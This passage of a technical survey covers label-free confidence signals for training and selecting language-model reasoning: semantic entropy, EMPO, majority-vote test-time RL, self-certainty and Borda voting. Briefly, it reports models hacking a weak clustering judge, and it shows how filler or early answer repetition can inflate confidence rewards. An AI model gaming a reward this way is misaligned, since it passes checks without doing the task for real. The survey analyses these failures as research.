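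Part of the advantage may therefore come from length. The AUROC also pools questions of very different difficulty and three sampling temperatures. At the highest temperature, the model's accuracy on GSM8K was only 24%, compared with 44% at the lowest. The example of an incorrect response includes stray Thai characters. Detecting such breakdowns is useful but easier than detecting a plausible mistake. The vote also favoured the new score, because it weighted each response by the inverse of its score plus 0.1. In the pair above, this gives the correct response 14 times the weight of the incorrect one under the instability score, but only 2.6 times under mean entropy.

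Mallappa separately tested whether the shape of the confidence curve matters. Confidence showed relatively more rapid fluctuation from token to token in incorrect responses. A length-adjusted score based on this fluctuation had an AUROC of 0.554 on MATH500 and 0.549 on GSM8K. The shape may carry some information of its own, but much less than the headline results for the instability score suggest.

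*EDIS* also used the score in training, giving more weight to stable correct responses and unstable incorrect ones. This requires knowing which responses are correct, so the score was not a label-free reward. With this weighting, majority-vote accuracy on a 40-problem competition set reached 66.8%, compared with 62.1% for a model that used the score only to select responses at test time. The thresholds have to be tuned for each model.

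### Entropy of an unfinished trace

A confidence score can also estimate whether a partial trace is worth continuing. *ExTra* tested this on 22 hard MATH-500 problems for which the small model Qwen3-1.7B had produced both correct and incorrect solutions. It cut sampled solutions off after 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of their steps. The model then wrote 16 continuations for each of 600 such prefixes, and *ExTra* took the share of correct continuations as the prefix's value.

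Within a problem, the mean token entropy of a prefix had a rank correlation of −0.229 with the prefix's value, so prefixes with lower entropy tended to do better. Pooling all problems weakened the correlation to −0.141. Mean entropy was the best of 21 measures, including 16 that used the correct answer. The strongest of those 16 had an absolute correlation of 0.098.

The relationship is still weak, since a correlation of −0.229 accounts for about 5% of the variation in ranks. Choosing the best of 21 measures on the same data also makes the relationship look somewhat stronger than it is. The reported p-value of 0.002 becomes about 0.04 after a standard correction for 21 comparisons.

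ExTra uses entropy to choose where the model resumes its reasoning, not as a reward. When every rollout for a problem fails, it selects a low-entropy prefix, has the model continue from there, and rewards the continuation only if the answer is correct. Used alone, this step raised average single-sample accuracy on six benchmarks from 47.1% to 48.0%, but lowered the share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts from 66.4% to 65.2%. Gains were larger only when the step was combined with a bonus for novel correct solutions.

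### Rewards from ranked self-certainty

In *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) derive a label-free reward from the distribution of token scores. They first sorted each response's tokens by self-certainty and trained separate models, each using the average score of a different band as its reward. With the most certain 10% of tokens, validation accuracy rose quickly and then fell a lot. With a middle band, it reached a high peak. With the least certain 10%, the model kept more of its early improvement and ended at about 60%.

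Selective Internal Feedback (SIF) compares responses across the whole range. It places ten windows of 100 tokens at even intervals along the sorted list and averages self-certainty in each. One response beats another if it has the higher average in at least eight windows. A response gets a reward of 1 if it beats at least three-quarters of the other eligible responses to the question, and 0 otherwise. The algorithm excludes responses under 550 tokens and skips groups in which all rewards are equal.

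Across 12 maths and science benchmarks, SIF raised the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from 24.0% to 39.2%, compared with 34.5% for Intuitor, which rewards mean self-certainty. SIF also averaged higher than Intuitor on Qwen3-1.7B (45.3% to 43.5%) and Llama-3.2-3B (26.2% to 24.9%). These figures compare SIF's final checkpoint with Intuitor's best one. On Llama, a majority-vote reward did better than both, at 27.1%.

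Most of the gains probably come from requiring a clear win over other responses and skipping cases without one. A binary reward alone doesn't explain them. When Lu and colleagues gave a reward of 1 to the two responses with the highest mean self-certainty, validation accuracy peaked at 75.9% but later fell to 6.1%. The ranked windows seem to contribute little, since removing them in a shorter experiment on five benchmarks lowered average accuracy only from 47.2% to 46.8%. Removing the vote among responses lowered it to 45.4%, and Intuitor reached 42.7%.

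The windows usefully prevent length alone from deciding a comparison. If two responses have the same distribution of token scores but different lengths, the longer one wins the five upper windows and the shorter one wins the five lower windows, so neither beats the other. But the windows don't protect against filler. If a response gains a few dozen tokens that are more certain than any it already had, and its other scores stay the same, nine windows rise. Only the last window, which holds the 100 least certain tokens, is unchanged, so the padded response beats the original.

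### Weighing the two approaches

A trace score uses hundreds or thousands of measurements, so it can separate responses whose final answers all have a probability of 0.99. It also works for essays and other outputs without a short answer. Most algorithms still reduce these measurements to one reward per response, so the reward doesn't identify which steps were good. The score also depends on wording, length and filler as well as on the reasoning.

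An answer score is mostly unaffected by style, but it can be high without any reasoning. A model that immediately replies "ten cents" to the bat-and-ball problem may be as certain as one that has worked through the algebra. Welch and colleagues' results also suggest that a model can easily raise the score by stating an answer early and repeating it.

For tasks with short answers, the evidence favours averaging answer probability across several traces, or counting answers, rather than relying on the probability after one trace. Repeating an answer within each trace doesn't make independent traces agree. For tasks without short answers, averaging confidence over the whole response is the simplest starting point, and a more elaborate trace score should first beat both that average and response length on samples from the same question.

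## Semantic entropy over clustered answers

Counting how many responses agree requires a rule for deciding which answers are the same. A program that compares text character by character would treat "five cents" and "$0.05" as different answers. Semantic entropy avoids this by grouping answers by meaning, then measuring how spread out they are across the groups.

*Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) introduced the measure with a question about the capital of France. Suppose a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with probability 0.4 and "London" with probability 0.1. The entropy over wordings is 0.94 nats, the same as if the second answer had been "Rome". Adding the probabilities of the two Paris answers gives 0.9 for Paris and 0.1 for London. The entropy is then 0.33 nats, which better reflects how little doubt the model has about the city.

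Kuhn and colleagues wanted to use semantic entropy to detect unreliable answers, not as a training signal. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) applied it to "confabulations", which are wrong answers that change with the random seed. For example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib may name the right protein variant in one sample and a different one in the next. Across 30 combinations of model and task, with ten samples per question, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790 for predicting which questions the model would get wrong, compared with 0.691 for an entropy that ignores meaning. High semantic entropy means that the model will probably get the question wrong, but it doesn't indicate which of the sampled answers is best.

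### Estimating semantic entropy

The simplest version has four steps:

1. Sample G outputs for one question.
2. Put outputs with the same answer into one cluster.
3. Divide the size of each cluster by G to get its share.
4. Compute the entropy of the shares.

Suppose a model answers the bat-and-ball problem eight times. Five responses give ten cents, two give the correct answer of five cents, and one gives a dollar. The shares are 0.625, 0.25 and 0.125, so the entropy is 0.294 + 0.347 + 0.260 = 0.90 nats. The entropy would be zero if all eight agreed and log 8, or 2.08 nats, if all eight differed. If three of the ten-cent responses were written "ten cents" and two "$0.10", and the two correct responses also differed in wording, comparing strings would produce five clusters and an entropy of 1.49 nats.

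Most of the difficulty is in the second step. For maths, a program can extract the final answers and check whether they are equal, so that 1/2 matches 0.5. For answers in ordinary language, a model has to judge whether they mean the same thing. Kuhn and colleagues put two answers in the same cluster if each follows from the other, given the question. Both directions are needed because "less than a dollar" follows from "five cents", but not the reverse. They used a small classifier trained to recognise such entailments, which was 92.7% accurate on trivia questions and 95.5% on questions about a passage. At those rates, checking all 28 pairs in a group of eight answers would produce one or two errors on average.

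To save time, the software usually compares a new output with only one member of each existing cluster. This works if equivalence is transitive, but a judge's decisions may not be. If the judge matches A with B and B with C but not A with C, the order of the outputs determines whether all three end up in the same cluster. *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward* (2026) avoids this by linking every matching pair and treating each connected set as a cluster, but a single false match can then merge two large clusters.

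In the third step, Kuhn and colleagues add up the model's probabilities for the outputs in each cluster instead of counting the outputs. Their printed estimator then averages the clusters' negative log-probabilities with equal weight, which would give 1.20 nats for the Paris example instead of 0.33. Farquhar and colleagues corrected this by rescaling the cluster probabilities to add up to one and weighting each cluster by its probability. They also tested the counting version, which performed about as well and doesn't need access to token probabilities.

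### From entropy to a reward

Semantic entropy can't serve directly as a group-relative reward because it has one value for the whole group. All eight rollouts in the example would get the same reward, −0.90, so every advantage would be zero. Multiplying another reward by the question's entropy wouldn't help either, because normalization within a group cancels any factor that applies to the whole question (Mehrish and Vascon, 2026, *CoRE*).

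In *Right Question is Already Half the Answer*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) therefore introduce Entropy Minimized Policy Optimization (EMPO), which rewards each rollout with the share of responses in its cluster. In the example, the five ten-cent responses get 0.625 each, the two five-cent responses get 0.25 each and the dollar response gets 0.125. The average reward is 0.469, which equals 0.625² + 0.25² + 0.125². As derived earlier, a reward of this kind increases the sum of squared answer probabilities.

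This sum usually rises as entropy falls, but not always. Eight rollouts split four to four have an average reward of 0.5 and an entropy of 0.69 nats. A split of six, one and one has a higher average reward, 0.594, but also a higher entropy, 0.74 nats. Moving from the first split to the second would therefore increase EMPO's average reward even though semantic entropy also increased. Rewarding the logarithm of the share would match the method's name more closely, since the average reward would then be the negative of the semantic entropy, or −0.90 in the earlier example.

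EMPO uses the entropy itself to choose questions, training only on those whose semantic entropy lies between a lower and an upper threshold. Zhang and colleagues argue that very high entropy indicates unreliable answers, while more training on questions with very low entropy risks overconfidence. Questions at the two extremes would contribute nothing even without the thresholds, because the shares are equal when all rollouts agree or all differ. The thresholds matter for groups just inside those extremes, where dividing by the standard deviation magnifies small differences. EMPO samples seven rollouts for maths problems. If six agree, the entropy is 0.41 nats and the other rollout gets an advantage of −2.45, even if it is the only correct one. If two match and the other five all differ, the entropy is 1.75 nats and the matching rollouts get +1.58 each, though their agreement may be a coincidence.

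*Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (Cao, Bai and colleagues, 2025) also applies semantic entropy to questions instead of responses. Its method sorts training problems from low to high entropy, so that the model starts with the ones it finds easier. The reward still comes from known answers.

### How well EMPO works

For maths, Zhang and colleagues trained on 20,000 problems without their answers and clustered the final answers with a rule-based program. For general reasoning, they used 18,000 questions from several academic fields, sampled 12 rollouts for each, and had a 1.5-billion-parameter model judge whether two final answers were equivalent. Neither setup penalized the trained model for moving away from its starting point. Using the judge raised the training time for a seven-billion-parameter model only from 12.4 to 14.6 hours on eight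 GPUs.

In the published version, EMPO raised the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on maths benchmarks from 33.7% to 51.6%. It raised Qwen2.5-7B from 32.1% to 50.1% on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. In an earlier version of the paper, the maths average rose from 30.7% to 48.1%, compared with 46.8% for GRPO trained on the correct answers.

The MMLU-Pro gain looks smaller next to another baseline in the same paper, which gives the untrained model five worked examples in its prompt.

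| Model | Untrained | Untrained, five examples | EMPO | GRPO with correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 6.8% | 35.3% | 34.1% | 35.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 32.1% | 46.8% | 50.1% | 54.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 32.7% | 51.4% | 58.8% | 59.6% |

The five-example prompt accounts for most of the gain at seven billion parameters and all of it at three billion. Much of what EMPO taught these models was probably to finish a solution and state the answer in the expected form. A reward for agreement can teach this quickly, since responses without a readable answer rarely agree with other responses. The 14-billion-parameter model, however, gained 7.4 points over the five-example prompt.

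The general-reasoning experiment also depended partly on labels. Zhang and colleagues discarded questions whose reference answers were missing or long, and questions to which a larger model gave very long responses. This left simpler questions with short answers, which are easier to cluster. Someone with only unlabelled questions could not apply the same filter.

EMPO failed on the base versions of Llama 3 because their answers were too inconsistent for training to converge. On the instruction-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, it raised average maths accuracy from 20.8% to 26.3%, close to the 27.0% from training on correct answers. Zhang and colleagues suggest that EMPO works better on the Qwen base models because their pretraining data included question-and-answer pairs.

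### Comparison with majority voting

*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the majority-vote reward instead. Its method, Test-Time Reinforcement Learning, trains a model on a benchmark's questions without the answers and then tests it on the same questions. For each question, it samples 64 responses, takes the most frequent answer as the label, and trains on 32 of the responses. The table compares the two rewards on the bat-and-ball example.

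| Answer | Rollouts | Cluster share | Advantage | Majority-vote reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten cents | 5 | 0.625 | +0.76 | 1 | +0.77 |
| Five cents | 2 | 0.25 | −1.07 | 0 | −1.29 |
| One dollar | 1 | 0.125 | −1.68 | 0 | −1.29 |

The leading answer gets almost the same advantage under majority voting and cluster share. The cluster share also distinguishes between the losing answers, penalizing the rarest one most. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticizes majority voting for discarding this information. When a group has only two clusters of different sizes, the two rewards give identical advantages, because normalization removes the difference in scale. They differ most in a tie. If four rollouts give one answer and four give another, the cluster share produces no update, but the code that Zuo and colleagues print picks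 whichever answer came first as the majority and penalizes the other.

TTRL raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500 and from 12.9% to 40.2% on the harder 2024 AIME. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, accuracy fell slightly, from 29.1% to 27.7%. These results are not comparable with EMPO's, because Zhang and colleagues kept the training and test questions separate. On another set of competition problems, TTRL raised a smaller model's average accuracy to more than 20 points above its initial majority-vote accuracy. The algorithm repeats the vote at each step, so the labels can improve along with the model.

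Zuo and colleagues also explain why training can work even when the majority vote is often wrong. Early in training, the majority answer was correct for only 37% of the AIME problems, yet 92% of the individual rewards were correct. The wrong answers varied widely, so most wrong rollouts didn't match the wrong label and correctly received a reward of 0. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit".

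The rewards are less useful than the 92% implies. Suppose two of eight rollouts share a wrong answer and the other six all differ, with one of them correct. Five of the eight rewards are right, because five wrong rollouts get 0. But the two matching rollouts each get an advantage of +1.73 and the other six each get −0.58, so the update strengthens the shared wrong answer and weakens the correct one.

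In *SARL*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared EMPO with the majority-vote reward under the same conditions, training Qwen3-4B on past AIME problems and averaging its accuracy over four maths benchmarks. Accuracy rose from 64.51% to 71.45% with EMPO, 71.12% with the majority-vote reward and 71.66% with a reward for matching the correct answers. The 0.33-point difference between the two label-free methods is too small to favour either, so the choice between them seems to matter little where a program can compare answers exactly.

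### Clustering errors

A judge can split one answer into several clusters or merge answers that differ. Splitting can change which answer wins. If four rollouts reach the correct answer and three share a wrong one, splitting the correct cluster into two pairs makes the wrong answer's cluster the largest. Farquhar and colleagues describe a real case in which the judge separated samples that gave the exact launch date of a British television service from samples that gave only the year, although the two didn't conflict.

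Merging is more dangerous in training because the model can learn to cause it. If the judge accepts a vague answer as equivalent to several specific ones, vague answers join the largest cluster and earn the highest reward. Zhang and colleagues first clustered free-form answers with DeBERTa, the kind of classifier Kuhn and colleagues had successfully used to flag unreliable answers in a fixed set of short responses. The clusters were poor, and the model frequently hacked the reward until the researchers switched to the 1.5-billion-parameter judge. The training questions called for more varied answers, such as matrices and lines of code, so the failure may come from the harder material as well as from exploitation.

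Responses without an answer need a separate rule. A program that returns an empty value for each unfinished response may put them all in one cluster. If that cluster is the largest, both rewards train the model not to answer. Excluding these responses from the count and giving them a reward of zero avoids this.

A judge is worth checking by hand before training, using pairs of answers to the planned questions. The sample should include pairs that differ only in precision, units or format, and pairs in which one answer is deliberately vague. False matches and false separations should be counted separately, because overall accuracy can hide the more harmful of the two.

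### Small groups and shared mistakes

Even with a perfect judge, a small sample can mislead. Suppose a model reaches the correct answer 60% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time. With eight samples, the wrong answer wins the majority vote 17% of the time and ties 23% of the time. With 64 samples, it wins only 4% of the time. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, a paper from November 2026, argues that training should account for how the vote's reliability varies between questions. Small samples also understate entropy on hard questions. Twenty equally likely answers have an entropy of 3.00 nats, but an estimate from eight samples can't exceed 2.08. This limit matters when a user sets EMPO's upper threshold.

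More samples don't help if the model's most common answer is wrong, as with ten cents in the bat-and-ball example. Farquhar and colleagues say that semantic entropy does not detect errors a model makes consistently. Using it as a reward reinforces those errors, and *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) illustrates how the share of a popular wrong answer can grow from round to round.

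Several methods from 2026 are meant to limit the damage. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) rewards an answer only if the agreement meets strict criteria, and labels some answers as negative. This guards against weak majorities but not against a mistake that nearly every rollout shares.

Mehrish and Vascon's method can select a minority answer. It links rollouts that have the same answer, with stronger links where the reasoning is similar and the mean log-probability is high, then searches for the most strongly connected group. If confidence is equal, two correct rollouts can beat five wrong ones only if the links between them are more than four times as strong. This threshold falls when the model is more confident in the correct rollouts and rises when it is more confident in the wrong ones, as it would be in the bat-and-ball example, where the stock phrasing of the wrong answer has the higher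 token probabilities. Across 42 model-benchmark pairs, the method gained 21.7 points over the untrained models, compared with 20.4 for majority voting.

### Open-ended tasks

*Self-Induced Outcome Potential* (Hu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) extends clustered rewards to agents that search for information over several turns. The method clusters the final answers by two-way entailment, then multiplies each cluster's share of the answers by an exponential factor that grows with how well the retrieved documents support the answer. If two clusters have shares of 0.625 and 0.25, the smaller one overtakes the larger when its exponent is higher by more than log(0.625/0.25), or about 0.92. The reward for each search turn depends on how much the turn raises the probability of the agent's final answer.

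On seven question-answering benchmarks, this did better than label-free methods that reward only the outcome, and its average score came close to that of a method trained on correct answers. The documents provide evidence from outside the model, which a pure confidence reward lacks, although misleading documents can still support a wrong answer. The questions have short answers, so the experiment doesn't test essays or long reports.

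Longer outputs are hard to cluster because two essays can agree on some points and not others. To handle this, Farquhar and colleagues split biographies into claims. For each claim, they generated questions that it would answer, sampled new answers, and computed semantic entropy over those answers. The method worked on 150 claims about 21 people, but it requires many extra model calls per response, which would take a lot of compute if repeated for every rollout in training.

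*Silence the Judge* (2026) replaces the judge with the model's internal activations at the last token, and rewards responses whose activations lie close together. In a test on school maths, 913 correct responses were on average 0.249 from the centre, and 34 incorrect ones were on average 1.029 from it. Over 96% of the responses were correct, so the centre was bound to fall among the correct ones. The test is therefore weak evidence of how the method performs on questions the model usually gets wrong.

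EMPO did poorly in the clearest test on open-ended tasks. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on prompts for creative writing, planning, coding and advice, then used an automated judge to score it on WildBench, a collection of real user requests. The overall score fell from 29.9 to 29.2, and the coding score from 14.7 to 12.9. They left out the majority-vote reward because such tasks have no common answer to vote on. A different label-free reward, based on the structure of the reasoning, raised the overall score to 39.0, so the model could improve on these prompts. One likely problem for EMPO is that long responses rarely mean the same thing. If all eight rollouts form separate clusters, the model learns nothing from them. In the remaining groups, the reward may depend mostly on responses wrongly judged to mean the same thing.

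Code has a similar problem, even though its behaviour is precisely defined. Correct programs can look completely different, a single faulty comparison can break a program that is otherwise nearly identical to a correct one, and no general procedure can decide whether two programs always behave alike. A practical substitute is to run all the programs on the same inputs and cluster them by their outputs. This requires suitable inputs and a safe place to run the code, and programs that share a bug still end up in the same cluster.

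## Ranking samples in best-of-N selection

Best-of-N selection takes less compute than any other way to test a confidence score, since it needs no training. A user scores the N responses and keeps the one with the best score. If the task has extractable answers, the user first discards any response from which a program can't extract one. To compare scores fairly, a user should apply them all to the same responses. For smaller values of N, Kang and colleagues used the first 4, 8, 16 and 32 of the 64 responses they had sampled for each question.

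Discarding responses without an answer can account for much of the gain from selecting responses by confidence. On LiveBench-Math, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct got 12.23% of the questions right with greedy decoding. Taking the first sampled response with a readable answer gave 17.66%, and taking the one with the highest self-certainty out of 32 gave 22.01%. More than half of self-certainty's lead over greedy decoding therefore probably came from having an answer, which makes the first readable answer a fairer baseline than greedy decoding.

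### Why a larger N is a harder test

A larger N makes it more likely that at least one response is correct, but also that at least one wrong response scores higher than the correct ones. Suppose 1% of responses are repetitive loops that are always wrong and always score higher than anything else. Choosing the highest-scoring response then selects a loop for 4% of questions at N = 4 and 47% at N = 64.

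Accuracy can fall as N grows even when a confidence measure has a good AUROC, because AUROC weights all pairs of correct and incorrect responses equally, while selection depends only on the top-scoring response. Suppose half of the responses are correct, and scores are normally distributed with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 for correct responses, and a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.5 for incorrect ones. The AUROC is 0.71, and a response that scores 2 is about twice as likely to be correct as incorrect. But a response that scores 4 is 1.7 times as likely to be incorrect as correct, because the incorrect scores are more spread out. As N grows, the top score tends to rise into this range. Users should therefore plot accuracy against N instead of testing a single value.

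### Kang and colleagues' comparison

Kang and colleagues made such a plot for LiveBench-Math, with N from 4 to 64 and results averaged over five repetitions. They defined six scores: mean log-probability, perplexity, token entropy, self-certainty, the sum of squared probabilities, and distributional perplexity. The first two select the same sample.

Perplexity did reasonably well at small N, but from N = 16 the scores based on the whole distribution were generally better. Accuracy kept rising at N = 32 and 64 only with self-certainty. With the other scores, it levelled off or declined after 16, as one would expect if samples with misleadingly high scores were increasingly ranked first. Kang and colleagues attribute the difference to the other scores' bias toward longer responses.

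The comparison covers one eight-billion-parameter model on one benchmark, where the model gets most problems wrong. Self-certainty's gains were also small, with accuracy of 20.87% at N = 8 and 22.01% at N = 32.

Kang and colleagues also tried replacing the uniform distribution in self-certainty with the average frequency of each token in the model's solutions to MATH training problems. At N = 64, this made little difference on MATH (56.78% against 56.46%) but lowered accuracy on GSM8K from 88.55% to 86.35%. The uniform distribution also has the advantage of not depending on a particular set of problems.

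### Self-certainty against majority voting

Majority voting is the obvious alternative when answers can be compared, and it beat self-certainty on all four benchmarks that Kang and colleagues tested with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In CRUXEval-O, the model predicts the output of short Python programs. The larger N is 32 for LiveBench-Math and 64 for the others.

| Benchmark | First readable answer | Self-certainty, N = 8 | Self-certainty, larger N | Majority vote, N = 8 | Majority vote, larger N |
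|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench-Math | 17.66% | 20.87% | 22.01% | 22.50% | 26.25% |
| GSM8K | 82.08% | 87.32% | 88.90% | 89.42% | 90.99% |
| MATH | 49.09% | 54.63% | 56.70% | 58.60% | 63.40% |
| CRUXEval-O | 42.93% | 45.38% | 45.83% | 47.58% | 50.42% |

On MATH, majority voting with 8 samples did better than self-certainty with 64. Going from 8 samples to 64 raised the score by 4.8 points with majority voting but only 2.1 with self-certainty.

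The results were similar for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a model trained on the outputs of a larger reasoning model. On the middle difficulty level of MATH with N = 64, self-certainty reached 84.08%, compared with 81.43% for the first readable answer and 87.62% for the majority vote. Self-certainty improved by less than one percentage point between N = 4 and N = 64.

Confidence scores are more useful for writing code, where a simple vote can't select the answer. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, selection by self-certainty beat greedy decoding for both Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the larger Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, and accuracy rose with N. Kang and colleagues compared this with universal self-consistency, in which the model reads all the responses and names the one most consistent with the rest. Universal self-consistency did worse than greedy decoding on the Llama model,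 and on the Qwen model it beat greedy decoding but did not beat self-certainty. Self-certainty fell far short of an oracle that picks a correct program whenever the set of responses contains one.

### Borda voting

A user can also combine a score with a vote. Kang and colleagues first tried two simple combinations on MATH. One added up the self-certainty of all responses with the same answer and reached 63.51% at N = 64, almost the same as the plain vote. Summing changes the result little because self-certainty varies only slightly between responses. For example, 30 responses that average 17.1 have a higher total than 28 that average 17.8 (513 to 498).

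Picking the answer with the highest average self-certainty was far worse. Accuracy fell from 46.92% at N = 8 to 32.94% at N = 64, well below the accuracy of taking the first readable answer. A frequent answer's average is close to the score of a typical response, but an answer that occurs only once can have an unusually high score. Larger samples contain more of these one-off answers, so one of them is more likely to be picked.

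Borda voting uses ranks instead. It sorts the N responses by confidence, and the response at rank r casts this many votes for its answer:

v(r) = (N − r + 1)ᵖ

The answer with the most votes wins. With p = 0, every response has one vote, which is majority voting. When p is large enough, the top response has more votes than all the others combined, which is selection by confidence alone. The method uses only the order of the scores, so it works equally well for scores with a narrow range or negative values.

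Suppose six responses, from most to least confident, have the answers A, B, B, C, C and C.

| p | Votes for A | Votes for B | Votes for C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | C |
| 1 | 6 | 5 + 4 = 9 | 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 | B |
| 3 | 216 | 125 + 64 = 189 | 27 + 8 + 1 = 36 | A |

Answer B wins for any p between about 0.5 and 2.5. It is fairly common and has fairly high confidence, though it ranks first in neither. In the bat-and-ball example, however, the five wrong responses also have the highest confidence, so their answer, ten cents, wins at every p.

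On MATH with N = 64, Borda voting with p = 1.2 reached 64.10% accuracy, compared with 63.40% for majority voting. At that setting, the more confident half of the responses accounts for about 78% of the vote weight. Raising p to 2 reduced accuracy to 60.02%. On the distilled model, the best setting beat majority voting by 0.44 points, or about five problems, in a single run.

The best p on MATH rose from 0.5 at N = 8 to 1.2 at N = 64. One likely reason is that a high p with only eight responses lets one or two of them decide the result, whereas the top quarter of 64 responses still contains 16. Kang and colleagues suggest p = 0.3 up to N = 16 and p = 1.2 from N = 32, but recommend a grid search where possible, which requires questions with known answers. The reported gains may be slightly too high, because they use whichever of several p values scored best on the test questions.

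### Comparisons on other models

Self-certainty's lead over the other scores has held up on some models but not all. *Reasoning or Fluency?* (Kim and Kim, 2026) tested selection from ten responses per question on five maths, science and logic benchmarks. The table shows its results, averaged over the benchmarks.

| Model | Self-certainty | Mean log-probability | Token entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 83.4% | 81.1% | 80.9% |
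| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 47.1% | 45.2% | 45.8% |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | 45.2% | 45.6% | 44.3% |

These figures come from the paper's appendix. Its main tables have different and less plausible ones, such as 36% for Qwen3-8B on GSM8K.

Kim and Kim also tested whether the scores measure reasoning. Kang and colleagues had suggested that self-certainty catches mistakes because an early error lowers the model's confidence in later steps. If so, the score should be much less useful when the steps are out of order. Kim and Kim shuffled the sentences of each response and recomputed the scores. Averaged over the three models, the accuracy of selection by self-certainty fell only from 58.6% to 57.3%. It was 56.2% when they scored the original responses with a half-billion-parameter model, which would struggle to follow the reasoning. They conclude that confidence scores mostly reflect fluency and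 familiar answer formats.

Even a drop of one or two points could remove a substantial part of the benefit of selection, because selection adds only a few points. In Kang and colleagues' experiments with Llama, choosing by self-certainty scored between 2.5 and 7.6 points higher than taking the first readable answer. Kim and Kim's tables don't include a random choice for comparison, so they don't show how much of the benefit was lost.

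As a remedy, Kim and Kim subtract half of a second score, computed by showing the model each step without the question or the earlier steps. The difference should isolate the confidence that comes from the connections between steps. They report an improvement over plain self-certainty, but in their table of averages the new score does worse on all five benchmarks when the responses are intact.

In *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured how well the scores separate correct from incorrect responses to the same question. They used 512 responses per question from five recent models, on two years of the AIME maths competition and on graduate-level science questions. Their self-certainty uses only the 20 most probable tokens. Their logit gap is the most probable token's logit minus that of the twentieth most probable token, rather than the second. The last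 column is the log-probability of the most probable token, even when a different token was sampled. The table gives the AUROC within a question, where 0.5 is chance.

| Model | Self-certainty | Logit gap | Negative entropy | Top token's log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.672 | 0.674 | 0.499 | 0.493 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.644 | 0.647 | 0.502 | 0.501 |
| Gemma 4-E4B | 0.655 | 0.656 | 0.666 | 0.667 |
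| Gemma 4-26B | 0.573 | 0.568 | 0.482 | 0.471 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.529 | 0.529 | 0.510 | 0.508 |
| Average | 0.615 | 0.615 | 0.532 | 0.528 |

Self-certainty is useful for ranking samples from the Qwen models, but entropy is not. On the small Gemma model, the choice of score makes almost no difference, and on GPT-OSS-20B no score does much better than chance. The scores that work on Qwen depend on fairly unlikely tokens. In a separate set of responses, replacing the third most probable token in the logit gap with the hundredth raised the AUROC for Qwen3-8B from 0.635 to 0.668 but made almost no difference for the Gemma models.

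All four scores were better at telling easy questions from hard ones than at ranking answers to the same question. Given two questions that the model answers correctly at different rates, the easier one had the higher average self-certainty 73% of the time. Part of this advantage comes from questions that the model always or never gets right. Without those, the figure falls to 66% and is no longer clearly different from the within-question result.

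AUROC figures that pool all questions can therefore be misleading. Suppose a model gets nine of ten responses right on an easy question, where every response scores 1, and one of ten right on a hard question, where every response scores 0. The pooled AUROC is 0.9, although the score can't pick out a correct response to either question. In Zhou and colleagues' data, the logit gap had a pooled AUROC of 0.799, but only 0.583 when counting just pairs of responses to the same question. About 99% of the correct-incorrect pairs came from different questions, so those pairs almost completely determined the pooled figure.

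The kind of text in a response also affects its score. Average self-certainty was 19.5 for tokens containing digits and 11.7 for ordinary words, so a response with more arithmetic gets a higher score whether or not the arithmetic is right. Zhou and colleagues tried giving words, digits, symbols and punctuation equal weight in the logit gap. This improved the within-question AUROC on four of the five models, but by less than 0.025.

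### Weighting and filtering votes

*Deep Think with Confidence* combines voting with the confidence score described earlier, averaged over the whole response or only a local part of it. The method can first discard all but the most confident responses. It then adds up the scores of the responses that give each answer.

With 512 responses per question, the plain majority vote averaged 83.0% over 23 combinations of model and benchmark. Weighting the votes by whole-response confidence left the average at 83.0%, presumably for the same reason that Kang and colleagues' sums had little effect. Filtering mattered more. Keeping the top 10% of responses before the weighted vote gave these averages:

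| Part of the response used for the score | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| First tenth | 81.9% |
| Whole response | 83.9% |
| Least confident window of 2,048 tokens | 84.4% |
| Last tenth | 84.6% |

Individual results include large gains and losses that don't show in the averages. Filtering by whole-response confidence raised the accuracy of an eight-billion-parameter DeepSeek model from 69.6% to 84.3% on HMMT, a set of 30 competition problems. It lowered GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy on the same set from 92.9% to 80.3%, a loss of about four problems, because the model's most confident responses sometimes gave the same wrong answer. Keeping the most confident 90% of responses is safer but hardly improves accuracy.

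Local confidence can also save computation by stopping a response early. The software first generates 16 complete responses to set a threshold, then abandons any later response whose average confidence over the current window falls below it. It stops sampling once one answer has 95% of the weighted vote. With a threshold that only the top 10% of the initial responses would pass, GPT-OSS-120B used 85% fewer tokens on the 2025 AIME, and its accuracy rose from 97.1% to 97.9%.

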